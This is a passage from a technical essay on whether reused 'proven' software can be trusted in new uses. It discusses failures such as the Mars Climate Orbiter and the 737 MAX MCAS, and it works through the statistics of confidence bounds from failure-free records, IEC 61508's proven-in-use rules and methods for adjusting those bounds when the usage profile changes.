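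Another difference from the Surveyor made the mistake much more damaging. The Surveyor had symmetrical solar panels, but the Orbiter's panel was on one side, so sunlight steadily added spin. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by turning the spacecraft over every day, but they dropped the plan without telling the navigators. The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. If the deviation grew in proportion to the number of firings, a tenth as many would have left the spacecraft about 17 kilometres too low instead of 170, and it would probably have survived. This is a rough estimate, since the timing of each firing also matters.

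The Orbiter therefore had both a change in the surrounding system (the new thrusters) and a new mix of familiar demands (more frequent firings). Neither exposed an old fault, because the Surveyor's equation had been correct. The adaptation introduced the fault, and the more frequent firings multiplied its effect.

The Surveyor's good record also did harm. NASA's board found that the navigators assumed the Orbiter was largely similar and so learned too little about it. They discovered only long after launch that it calculated the effects of its own thruster firings and sent the results to Earth. Those calculations used the right units, and an early comparison with the tracking data might have exposed the mistake. Leveson adds that technical managers had accepted the argument that the software was "just like MGS" (the Surveyor) without looking into its details.

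### Wider authority: MCAS on the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system. MCAS is meant to improve handling at certain combinations of speed and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

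Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed flight and extended it to low speeds in 2016. According to AirInsight, an aviation news site summarising a congressional investigation, Boeing did not re-evaluate the redesigned system. A few hours after Boeing won approval for the redesign, the FAA agreed to remove MCAS from the crew's manual. The FAA's later review of the aircraft (FAA, 2022) listed three safety problems with MCAS itself: its use of a single angle-of-attack sensor, its repeated commands after each reset, and its authority over the aircraft's trim. On both 737 MAX flights that crashed, false readings from one sensor led MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

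With MCAS, Boeing mainly carried over the description of an existing function. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* quotes the minutes of a 2013 meeting at which employees worried that presenting MCAS as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. Boeing had also used an earlier MCAS on a 767 tanker, but an international panel of regulators found that the 737 version's differences in function and implementation were important enough that the FAA's engineers should have treated it as novel. Boeing replied that its employees had repeatedly told regulators about MCAS by name and called it new.

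The redesign extended MCAS to low-speed flight, a new class of demand, without a new evaluation. But MCAS had no service record on the 737 before the MAX, so this is the weakest of the five examples of proven software failing. The wider authority was also not the whole cause, as the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee also faults how Boeing and the FAA handled the certification.

### How reuse usually turns out

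The Therac-25 is the only one of these cases in which a known fault from an older system caused harm in a new one. The Patriot and the Orbiter failed because of faults that engineers introduced while adapting the software, and neither HAKUTO-R nor MCAS had a comparable service record. The cases are also a biased sample, because investigators write reports about failures and rarely about reused components that work well. They can't show how often reuse fails, or whether new code would have done better.

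Projects chosen without regard to whether they failed provide better evidence. *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment* (Thomas, Delis and Basili, 1997) covers seven simulators from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with 3,259 components and about 121,000 program statements. It sorts the components by how much the developers had changed them and counts a defect each time a component needed correction because of an error.

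| Origin of component | Defects per 1,000 statements | Errors that took over a day to correct | Staff-hours of rework per 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 24.8 | 10.1% | 118 |
| Reused, more than 25% changed | 19.5 | 17.7% | 157 |
| Reused, less than 25% changed | 10.5 | 13.1% | 77 |
| Reused unchanged | 2.1 | 22.4% | 15 |

Unchanged components had about a twelfth as many defects as new ones. Their errors more often took over a day to correct, perhaps because the developers knew the code less well or because earlier projects had already removed the easy errors. But unchanged components had so few errors that their total rework was still 88% lower. Extensively modified components had no significant advantage over new code. This fits the Patriot and Orbiter cases, where adapting the software introduced the error.

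The unchanged components were simpler, with about half as many statements as new ones and fewer links to other parts of the program. Their size does not explain the result, since smaller components generally had more defects per statement, but developers may have reused the parts that were easiest to get right. The projects also came from a single organisation, which built similar simulators and designed its components for reuse. Thomas and colleagues contrast Goddard, where new code had the larger share of specification errors, with an earlier study in which modified modules had more than their share, apparently because nobody had written the specifications with different contexts in mind.

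Industrial studies have found similar results. *Quality, productivity and economic benefits of software reuse* (Mohagheghi and Conradi, 2007) reviewed eleven papers, five of which linked systematic reuse to significantly fewer problems for a given amount of code. *An Empirical Study of Software Reuse vs. Defect-Density and Stability* (2004) examined a large telecom system at Ericsson. The system's reused components had fewer defects for their size than the others, and fewer after delivery, but a larger share of their defects were of the highest severity.

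Reused code often has fewer faults, at least where an organisation plans for reuse and stays in a familiar field, but it can still fail more often in a new use. Suppose a new component has ten faults, each causing a failure on one demand in 100,000, while a reused component has one fault, which caused a failure on one demand in a million in its old use. If the new use triggers that fault on one demand in a thousand, the reused component will fail ten times as often as the new one. This can happen because long service tends to remove the faults that the old users met often and leave those they seldom or never triggered.

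Leveson studied five spacecraft accidents, including Ariane 5 and the Mars Climate Orbiter, and concluded that safe use in one environment provides no information about safety in another. She thinks reused software is probably less safe than new software, because its designers wrote its requirements for a different system. She argues that in most software-related accidents, the software did exactly what its designers intended, but they had misunderstood what would be safe.

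Her distinction between reliability and safety limits what the Goddard figures can show. A count of errors found during development may miss software that meets its specification but is dangerous in its new setting. But "no information" is too strong. If the old and new uses share some demand classes, and the surrounding system treats the results in the same way, the old record is evidence about those classes. She also chose only accidents, so her five cases cannot show that reused software is less safe than new software on average.

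She argues more convincingly that a good record can make people less careful. In April 1999 a Titan rocket left a Milstar military satellite in a useless orbit because an engineer had entered a wrong constant in its upper-stage software. The programme office had judged the software "mature, stable" and free of past problems, and since 1994 had halved its support for monitoring development and testing. The earlier flights were no evidence that the new constant was right. The constant belonged to a filter that the satellite did not need. Engineers had kept the filter for "consistency", much as the Ariane 5 team kept the alignment function for commonality.

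Leveson does not oppose reuse, but she wants engineers to analyse the safety of reused software in each new system, because testing alone is not enough. Where that analysis would be too difficult or expensive, she says, rewriting the software may be better. She expects the most trouble with commercial software, because its makers include as many features as possible to suit different customers, and each feature makes the analysis harder.

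## What a record without failures shows, and when standards accept it

If a program has run without failing, its record can show that it probably fails less often than some stated limit, provided that future demands resemble past ones. Engineers call this limit a *confidence bound*. The record can't show that the program has no faults, no matter how long it is. The bound is easy to calculate, and most disputes about proven software are about whether the calculation applies.

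### From clean demands to a bound

Suppose a program has met N demands without a failure. If it fails on each demand with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)ᴺ. The larger q is, the less likely the record becomes. To find the bound, an engineer chooses a small probability α and looks for the q that would make the clean record exactly that unlikely:

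(1 − q)ᴺ = α

For small q this gives

q ≈ ln(1/α) / N

The confidence level is 1 − α. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the failure probability is below about 3/N after N demands without a failure (the "rule of three"). The 3 becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

For software that runs continuously, the same reasoning applies to a failure rate λ and a number of clean hours T:

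λ = ln(1/α) / T

A claim of less than one failure per 100,000 hours therefore needs about 230,000 hours without failure at 90% confidence, 300,000 at 95% or 461,000 at 99%. Ladkin's essay on the temperature sensor gives 300,000 hours for 90% and 461,000 for 95%, but *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) correctly gives them for 95% and 99%. The hours can be added up across copies, so 35 copies running for a year would supply the 300,000.

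Strictly, 95% confidence means that if the true failure probability were above the bound, a record this long without failures would occur less than one time in twenty. Ladkin and Littlewood describe it more simply, as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true. Their reading depends on how likely each value of q seemed beforehand. If all values from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the two readings give almost the same number.

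A record with one failure is still useful, because the 95% bound rises only from 3/N to about 4.7/N, as long as nobody changes the software. Once engineers correct the fault, they have a new version, and the count starts again from zero.

Nuclear engineers have used this calculation for reactor protection systems. The software-based primary protection system at Sizewell B, a British reactor, had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. This requirement was fairly modest because the reactor had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. The formula requires about 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%. Real demands on such a system may come a year apart, too rarely for its service record to reach those numbers, so the engineers had to simulate them. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system*, describe the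 programme, which used a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, report that statistical testing eventually demonstrated the required figure with high confidence.

The energy company EDF has planned a larger programme of 50,000 tests on the final version of the protection software for its new reactor at Hinkley Point C, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. If every test succeeds, there will be 99% confidence that the software fails no more than about once in 11,000 demands.

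### When the bound applies

The bound holds for a new use only if the new demands come from the same profile as the old ones and the software has not changed. The chance of failure must also stay constant and not depend on earlier demands, and someone must have noticed any failure that occurred.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new profiles be identical, not merely similar. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The supplier's service record omits this mode because nobody regards it as normal use. If the new system occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, even though the two profiles differ in only one input. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a chapter on evaluating critical systems, explains that software has many sharp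 choice points, where a slight difference in input can produce completely different behaviour.

How much a small change in profile matters depends on the failure rate being claimed. If one demand in a thousand is of a new kind that always fails, the probability of failure rises by about 0.001. This hardly affects a claim of one failure in ten demands, but it is a hundred times the limit for a claim of one in 100,000. Engineers can sometimes adjust the bound on failure probability for a changed profile, if they know enough about how the old demands were distributed.

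Even one installation may need several profiles. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out in a research report that a protection system receives different patterns of temperature and pressure in different kinds of accident. Each pattern exercises different parts of the software, so the probability of failure may differ.

The requirement for a constant, independent chance of failure has caused more argument. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, describe a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs. The counter can only hold numbers up to 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and then fails. Its record of successful runs does not show whether the next run will succeed. They conclude that this kind of statistical model is "fundamentally flawed" for most software.

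Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that a trial is not properly defined if its result depends on what earlier runs left in memory. Such runs are not independent, so the formula does not apply. Engineers can often fix this by resetting the software before each demand, as they do with many protection systems. Where the software must remember earlier inputs, they can count the sequence from one reset to the next as one demand.

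Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies for one hour each doesn't show how one copy will behave over a longer period. Ladkin sees no relevant difference between a million trials on one copy and one trial on each of a million copies. He is right if the software restarts for every trial. But the Patriot battery at Dhahran lost its target because a timing error had grown for 100 hours, and no number of one-hour runs would have revealed that error.

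Operating systems are an especially difficult case. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) imagines a customer who needs an operating system to fail less than once in 10 million hours and has a record of about 100 million failure-free hours. That is more than enough hours, but an operating system carries information over from one hour to the next. One demand therefore has to be a whole session from start-up to shutdown, and the same session is unlikely to occur twice. Ladkin argues that the new use would have to repeat exactly the recorded sessions. This is too strict, because two sets of sessions can come from the same profile without sharing any. But it is very hard to check that two profiles match when sessions don't repeat.

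Failures can also go unnoticed. If the logs miss half of all failures at random, the true upper bound on the failure rate is twice the calculated one. A fault that stops the logging as well as the software is worse, because no number of apparently failure-free hours can rule it out.

Finally, the software may depend on something that nobody recorded as an input. Ladkin (2022) retells how researchers took a ship through an area of the North Sea where GPS signals were jammed. The ship's radar stopped working, although its manufacturer said it did not use GPS. One small component turned out to rely on GPS for its timing. Years of service with normal GPS reception would have supported a very good bound without revealing this dependence.

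### A sensor with half a million clean hours

Ladkin's temperature sensor, which crashed in a plant that reached extreme heat every day, had a record that looked sufficient. A hundred sensors had run version 1.4 of its software for up to a year, accumulating over 500,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The new plant required less than one such failure per 100,000 hours. By the formula, 500,000 hours without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in 167,000 hours at 95% confidence, or one in 109,000 at 99%. Either claim would have met the requirement. In the new plant, the sensor failed about every two weeks (336 hours), nearly 300 times the permitted rate.

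The calculation was correct, but several of its conditions did not hold. The usage profile had changed, and the supplier had replaced the supporting chips after persuading the assessor that the new ones would behave identically. Failures may also have gone undetected, because the fault was in the code that kept the logs, and Ladkin asks whether that code could have recorded its own crash. More hours of operation in the old plants would have tightened the bound without correcting any of these problems.

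In Ladkin's story, the supplier repairs the fault and releases version 1.5, which has no record of its own. It also checks the measuring code and rewrites the logging code from scratch. It then sells another hundred sensors to plants like the new one, and within a year it has half a million failure-free hours under the new usage profile. The next customer needs less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 2.3 million failure-free hours at 90% confidence, or 3 million at 95%. The supplier tells the customer to come back in two or three years. The customer instead buys from a competitor that keeps far fewer logs but has followed the development methods in the standard.

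This ending is invented, but a supplier that looks hard for failures will find more of them than one that doesn't, so keeping poor logs can make a product look better. Ladkin suggests that the careful supplier might learn more from its data by modelling the software as a set of states, with a probability for each move between them. He leaves open whether this would justify the stronger claim.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

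Critical aircraft systems must fail far less often than a reactor's protection software. Engineers have worked with a maximum failure probability of around 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) for a flight of one to ten hours. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test such a claim in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take 114,155 years on average. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years. Supporting the claim at 95% confidence would take three times as long, with no failures during the test.

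Butler and Finelli found that *reliability growth models* would also require too much testing. These models predict a program's future reliability from how quickly it improves as engineers find and correct faults. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of correction. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 corrections, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

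The problem is less severe for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take an average of 16 days to reach the first failure at the same very low failure rate. They warn that slower systems usually do more work per input, so the real tests would take longer. A flight-control system typically receives at least ten inputs a second, so its engineers cannot speed up testing this way.

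Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they say that other authors often credit them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they never proposed. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do. Faster computers have since made very large numbers of simulated tests possible, but this makes doubts about the test equipment and the oracle more important. If there is a 5% chance that the oracle cannot recognise some serious kind of failure, even a billion tests with no detected failures will not remove that doubt.

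A clean record also says little about a future much longer than itself. If every value of q seemed equally likely at the start, then after N clean demands the chance that the next N will also be clean is

(N + 1) / (2N + 1)

which is only slightly more than a half. A fleet of aircraft will fly for far more hours than anyone can test it beforehand. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a mailing-list discussion, one contributor infers from Boeing's accident statistics that the critical computers on aircraft like the Airbus A320 have achieved about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. That figure rests on hundreds of millions of hours in service, so nobody could have had it before the first passengers flew.

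Engineers can sometimes go further by combining different kinds of evidence. The chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's approach describes a system with a complex main channel and a much simpler backup. Suppose tests show that the main channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and analysis of the backup leaves a one-in-1,000 chance that it contains any fault. Allowing 10⁻⁵ for causes that would disable both, the probability that the whole system fails is at most about

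10⁻⁵ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Almost all of this comes from the shared causes. The method would not have helped Ariane 5, whose two units ran the same software.

Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* questions whether the software itself always needs such a low failure rate. As Ladkin and Littlewood summarise his argument, other safeguards may prevent a failure from causing an accident, and engineers correct faults once they show up in service, which together can limit the expected number of accidents. This seems reasonable where failures are usually survivable, but a new use may lack the old safeguards, as the Therac-25 did.

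### What the standards ask for

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels* by how often a safety function may fail dangerously. It recommends software development methods for each level but, as Ladkin and Littlewood explain, does not require anyone to show that the software itself meets that limit. Existing software can also qualify as proven in use, and the 2010 edition requires only that the new use be "sufficiently similar" to the old.

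Annex D in Part 7 of the standard offers guidance on the statistics but imposes no requirements. Daniels and Tudor reprint its table of the failure-free history needed for each level. The table below compares the annex's figures for continuously running software with those of Ladkin and Littlewood, at 95% confidence.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, Ladkin and Littlewood | Clean hours, Annex D |
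|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 million |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 3 billion |

Annex D's figures are ten times higher because they are for the strict end of each range. The sensor's supplier would have fallen well short of them. (The reprinted table gives 460,000 hours for level 1 at 99% confidence, which must be a misprint for 4.6 million because it is lower than the figure at 95%.) Littlewood and Strigini add in their 2022 letter that the table should not state its claims as ranges, since users want to know only that the failure rate is below a limit.

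The larger problem is that developers can easily use the table without checking its conditions. Assessors have told Ladkin and Littlewood about many developers who want to "put in the numbers" from their service records and read off a level. Annex D describes the approach as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, but Ladkin considers it close to infeasible for them.

The standard's committees have tried to tighten the rules. In April 2013 the chair of the group responsible for the software part asked its German members to draft stricter conditions for proven in use. They finished about three pages that July, according to a message from Ladkin quoted in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013). The draft was meant to ensure that the proposed use had the same relevant statistical properties as the recorded use. The committee hoped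 to publish it as a technical specification and perhaps include it in the next edition, then provisionally scheduled for 2016. Both sides in the 2022 dispute over software statistics were still citing the 2010 edition.

Part 8 of ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, covers proven-in-use arguments. In civil aviation, DO-178C sets objectives for software development that are stricter when a failure would be more serious. It states that meeting them "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Daniels and Tudor report strong lobbying to let developers use software that was not written to any standard if it has enough service history. The aviation bodies RTCA and EUROCAE have asked a joint committee for guidance on service history and on commercial and open-source software.

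Britain's nuclear industry uses service history as one kind of evidence among several. Kuball (2024), in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*, describes how EDF assesses commercial devices that contain software. EDF examines how the manufacturer developed the device, then separately builds confidence in it for the particular application. Prior use is one of eleven measures listed for building that confidence, alongside others such as code analysis and statistical testing.

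One of its tests shows why EDF also examines the particular application. A device had to raise an alarm if strain changed by more than 60 units in seven seconds. Engineers had already tested the device extensively, but not for this alarm. They ran more than 3,000 tests of about a minute each, varying the change in strain at random, and the device missed some changes just beyond the limit. An undocumented feature was rounding the seven seconds down to five. The engineers changed the settings and ran a new set of tests without a failure. Users who had only set the device to multiples of five seconds would not have met this problem, however long they had used it.

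### The case for accepting service history

Strict conditions can also lead to poor decisions. Ladkin's 2022 paper describes a colleague whose company makes sensors for chemical plants and other industrial processes. The sensors' software has not caused a failure in decades. The company designed the sensors before IEC 61508 existed, so their development did not follow its rules. Ladkin says the standard nominally requires the company to rewrite the software for a new safety-critical application. That would replace code that has worked for decades with code that has almost no record of use and might contain new faults.

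This argument is strong when the new application resembles the old ones, and the low defect rate of unchanged components in the NASA projects also supports it. The argument is weaker when the profile changes, as Ladkin's own story of the temperature sensor shows. But rewriting the software does not solve this problem, because the new code has no record under either profile. The old code at least has evidence for the demands that the two uses share. Engineers would have to test or analyse either version for the remaining demands.

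Michael's argument also depends on how his company knows that the software never failed. A customer who replaces a faulty sensor without investigating it may never learn whether the software caused the fault. Complete logs from fewer hours of operation are therefore stronger evidence than decades without a failure report from customers.

Daniels and Tudor would rather rely on careful development and mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. They say that in nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor, no airliner in passenger service has been lost because software developed under these standards failed to meet its requirements. They acknowledge accidents in which the requirements themselves were unsafe, including the two 737 MAX crashes.

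Littlewood and Strigini reply that this argument also relies on a record without failures but omits the calculation. To support it, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of the systems achieved the required failure rate and that the standard was the reason. They accept that good development practice is evidence of reliability, but they want engineers to say how much it adds. They also think that testing date-dependent software without a proper sample of the dates on which it will run is a textbook mistake and doesn't justify giving up statistics.

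That last point answers an example from Daniels and Tudor, who imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it ran from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, it would accumulate 35,040 hours without failure and then fail the next day. They say such a record would have given "a high degree of confidence that the software is correct". But at 95% confidence, the formula supports only a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours. A program that fails once every four years would satisfy that claim.

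Littlewood and Strigini's position seems stronger for systems with modest requirements and well-understood demands, such as reactor protection. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in all. He therefore expects standards to leave quantification out of their explicit objectives. An engineer who only follows a standard may then miss a chance to reduce risk.

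## Calculating a failure bound for a new profile

Engineers can sometimes still use a failure-free record when the mix of demands changes. Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how far the confidence bound has to rise, given the number of failure-free tests in each demand class and the probability of each class in the new use. They assume that the failure probability within each class stays the same, so their method suits a new mix of familiar demands but not a change in the surrounding system.

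### The scale factor

Let p̂ᵢ be class i's share of the old demands, pᵢ its share of the new ones, and qᵢ the program's failure probability in that class. The new failure probability is p₁q₁ + … + pₘqₘ. Multiplying and dividing each term by p̂ᵢ gives

Q_new = (p₁/p̂₁) p̂₁q₁ + … + (pₘ/p̂ₘ) p̂ₘqₘ

Without the ratios in brackets, this would be the old failure probability. If S is the largest of those ratios, then

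Q_new ≤ S × Q_old

S is the *scale factor*. In the invoice example, handwritten invoices made up 0.001 of the wholesaler's demands and 0.1 of the builder's, so S is 100. The builder's failure probability was 68 times the wholesaler's. If both know their mix of invoices, the wholesaler needs only its overall failure rate, 0.0003, to work out that the builder's is at most 0.03.

The same factor applies to a confidence bound. Bishop and Povyakalo derive it by asking which failure probabilities are compatible with a clean set of tests. If class i received nᵢ tests, the chance that every test succeeds is

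(1 − q₁)^n₁ × … × (1 − qₘ)^nₘ

They keep every combination of q's for which this chance is at least α (0.05 for 95% confidence) and look for the combination with the highest overall failure probability. The exact problem can have as many as 2ᵐ − 1 candidate solutions, so they replace each (1 − q)ⁿ with e^(−nq), which is never smaller. This lets in a few extra combinations, so any error is on the safe side. The condition becomes

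n₁q₁ + … + nₘqₘ ≤ ln(1/α)

The right-hand side, about 3 at 95% confidence, works like a budget. Raising qᵢ uses up the budget at a rate of nᵢ and adds to the overall failure probability at a rate of pᵢ. The highest overall figure therefore comes from spending the whole budget on the class with the largest pᵢ/nᵢ:

bound = (largest pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If the tests match the new profile, each of these ratios is 1/N, and the bound is the usual ln(1/α)/N. If they don't match, the bound is S times as high at any confidence level.

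S can't be less than 1, because both sets of shares add up to 1. It therefore never lowers the failure bound, even for a user whose demands all come from the program's easiest class. If half the tests were in that class, S is 2, because only half of the tests are relevant to this user's demands.

Dividing N by S gives the number of tests that are still relevant. An engineer would keep every test in the class with the largest ratio and discard tests from the other classes until the remaining tests matched the new profile. Miller and colleagues suggested this method in 1992 but, according to Bishop and Povyakalo, did not formally justify it.

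### Six tests out of 3,000

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the method with 3,000 tests that ran without a failure, divided among five classes of demand. Only six of the tests are in class 3. Under the new profile, a tenth of all demands moves from class 5 to class 3.

| Class | Clean tests | Share of tests | Share of new use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 0.078 | 0.078 | 1 |
| 2 | 540 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 1 |
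| 3 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.102 | 51 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.8 |
| All | 3,000 | 1 | 1 | |

The 95% failure bound is 0.001 under the tested profile and 0.0509 under the new one. The new bound is 51 times as high, as if the engineers had run only 59 tests.

The exact bound is a little lower. Six clean tests are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability in class 3 of up to

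1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.393

Multiplying 0.393 by the class's share of 0.102 gives 0.0401. The approximation uses 3/6, or 0.5, in place of 0.393. It is useless when the decisive class has had fewer than three tests (five at 99% confidence), because its bound on the failure probability then exceeds 1.

The bound has risen fortyfold, although nine-tenths of the use is the same as before. It rose because six tests are very little evidence about a kind of demand that now makes up a tenth of the total. The program may be no less reliable than before, and it may have no faults at all.

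A rival formula, which Ehrenberger published in 2013, gives a much lower figure:

bound = ln(1/α) × (p₁²/n₁ + … + pₘ²/nₘ)

The formula gives about 0.006 for the new profile, less than a sixth of the exact bound. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.00207, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α) and did not reduce class 5's share.) The formula counts each class's share twice. Six failure-free tests in class 3 show only that the program fails on no more than 39% of such demands, but the formula in effect assumes a limit of about 5%. Bishop and Povyakalo found the formula valid only when the tests are in proportion to the new profile for every class the new user needs.

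### Where extra tests help most

One poorly tested class can determine the whole bound, so a few more tests in that class can lower it considerably. Suppose the engineers run another 300 tests in class 3, a tenth of the original number, and all succeed. The ratio for class 3 falls to 0.102/306, or 1/3,000, and the bound for the new profile returns to 0.001.

But the engineers may not know which class will grow. If a tenth of all use could move into any one class, the weakest is class 1, which has 234 tests and a share that could reach 0.178. The bound is then about 0.0023. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.0022, but the 2.3-fold increase they also report gives 0.0023.) Adding 300 tests to every class, or 1,500 in all, would keep the bound at 0.001 whichever class grew.

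Rare classes need fewer extra tests. If engineers think a situation accounts for one demand in a million but it could be one in 10,000, the bound could rise about a hundredfold. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum number of tests for every class. For 50 very rare classes with five tests each, this adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for the original claim of one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support that claim for Sizewell B, so 250 more would have been a 5% increase. Five tests in a class protect the bound as long as the class's true share stays below about one demand in 900.

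Covering every possible profile takes many more tests. A profile could consist entirely of one class, so each class would need enough tests to support the claim by itself. For a bound of 0.001 at 95% confidence, that is about 3,000 tests per class, or 15,000 for the five classes in the example.

### Demands nobody has tested

A class with no tests does not appear in the condition on the q's, so its failure probability could be anything up to 1. The bound is therefore at least that class's share of the new use.

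Suppose the new use in the example includes a sixth kind of demand, which makes up 2% of the total, while the other five keep their old proportions. The bound is

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.021

A million more tests in the first five classes would reduce the bound only to about 0.02. But 60 failure-free tests in the sixth class would bring it back to 0.001, because 0.02/60 is again 1/3,000.

The calculation leaves out other evidence, such as an analysis of the code that will handle the new demands. It also requires someone to notice any new kind of demand and estimate its share. An engineer can add a class for "everything else", but its share will be a guess.

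### What Ariane 4's flights could show

Ariane 4's record is a case of an untested class that made up the whole of the new use. The inertial unit had flown on 57 successful Ariane 4 launches, according to Furniss, who covered the inquiry for *Flight International* in 1996. (The article dates the first of them to 1998, which must be a misprint for 1988.)

Fifty-seven is best treated as an upper limit. According to *Un demi-siècle d'aéronautique en France* (Bergounioux, Bigot and colleagues, 2004), a British unit made by Ferranti guided Ariane 4 on its first flight in 1988, with one of these units, the new French model from SFENA (later part of Sextant Avionique), as the backup. CNES and its contractors soon switched to two SFENA units. The early flight with one unit of each kind is weaker evidence, and each later flight counts only once, because its two units were identical.

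Even with all 57 flights, the record was short. At 95% confidence, it supports only the claim that the unit's software fails on no more than about 5% of flights on Ariane 4, the rocket it was designed for.

If Ariane 5 flights on the new trajectory are a separate class, that class had no tests and made up all of the new use, so the bound on the failure probability is 1, which is no limit at all. The earlier flights provide no evidence to distinguish a perfect unit from one that would fail on every new flight, but the bound does not predict failure. To support the same 5% claim for Ariane 5, the engineers would have needed 57 simulations without a failure, representing the range of possible flights.

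This result depends on treating Ariane 5 flights as a separate class. If the team had defined the class as "launches of an Ariane rocket", it would have contained 57 clean flights, the scale factor would have been 1, and the bound for Ariane 5 would have been 5%. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula would not have exposed the mistake. Demands belong in one class only if the program is about equally likely to fail on each. The inertial unit's chance of failure depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity early in the flight.

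### Counting how often the code runs

Sorting demands into classes takes judgement, but a computer can automatically record how often each part of a program runs. Another way to adjust for a new profile may be to compare these counts instead of the demands.

Wohlin made an early proposal of this kind in 1995, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*. It was meant for systems such as telephone exchanges, whose services change so often that complete retesting each time would cost too much. In his invented example, code inspections suggest that four services contain 15 faults, and testing finds seven, leaving eight. Wohlin then simulates the new usage and notes how long the program runs before each remaining fault causes a failure. The requirement is 50 time units between failures, and six of the seven intervals are shorter, so the software needs more work before its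 use changes. The result depends on an estimate of how many faults remain in each service and how readily each one causes a failure. Wohlin acknowledged that only experience could show whether the procedure predicts the reliability users would see.

Bishop needs only an estimate of the total number of faults. He begins with a program whose engineers correct each fault as soon as it causes a failure. If a fault has probability λ of causing a failure on any one test, the chance that it stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next is

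λ(1 − λ)ᵀ

This chance is small when λ is large, because the engineers will probably have found the fault already, and when λ is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is highest when λ = 1/(T + 1), and even then it is below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has a failure probability below N/(eT) after T tests. With ten faults and 10,000 tests, that bound is 0.00037. Unlike a confidence bound, this figure is an average and has no confidence level.

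To adjust the figure for a new profile, Bishop divides the program into *segments*, stretches of code that always run from beginning to end. He assumes that each fault lies in one segment, that every line is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a faulty segment causes failures in proportion to how often it runs. Suppose segment j has Lⱼ of the program's L lines and runs xⱼ times per test and x′ⱼ times per demand in the new use. The limit then changes by a factor of

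(L₁/L)(x′₁/x₁) + (L₂/L)(x′₂/x₂) + …

Bishop's simplest example is a program with three segments of ten lines each. The first segment always runs, and the program then branches to one of the other two. Bishop compares an even split between the branches with a split of 99 to 1.

| Segment | Runs, even split | Runs, uneven split | Ratio if tested evenly, used unevenly | Ratio if tested unevenly, used evenly |
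|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Branch 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 1.98 | 0.505 |
| Branch 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 50 |
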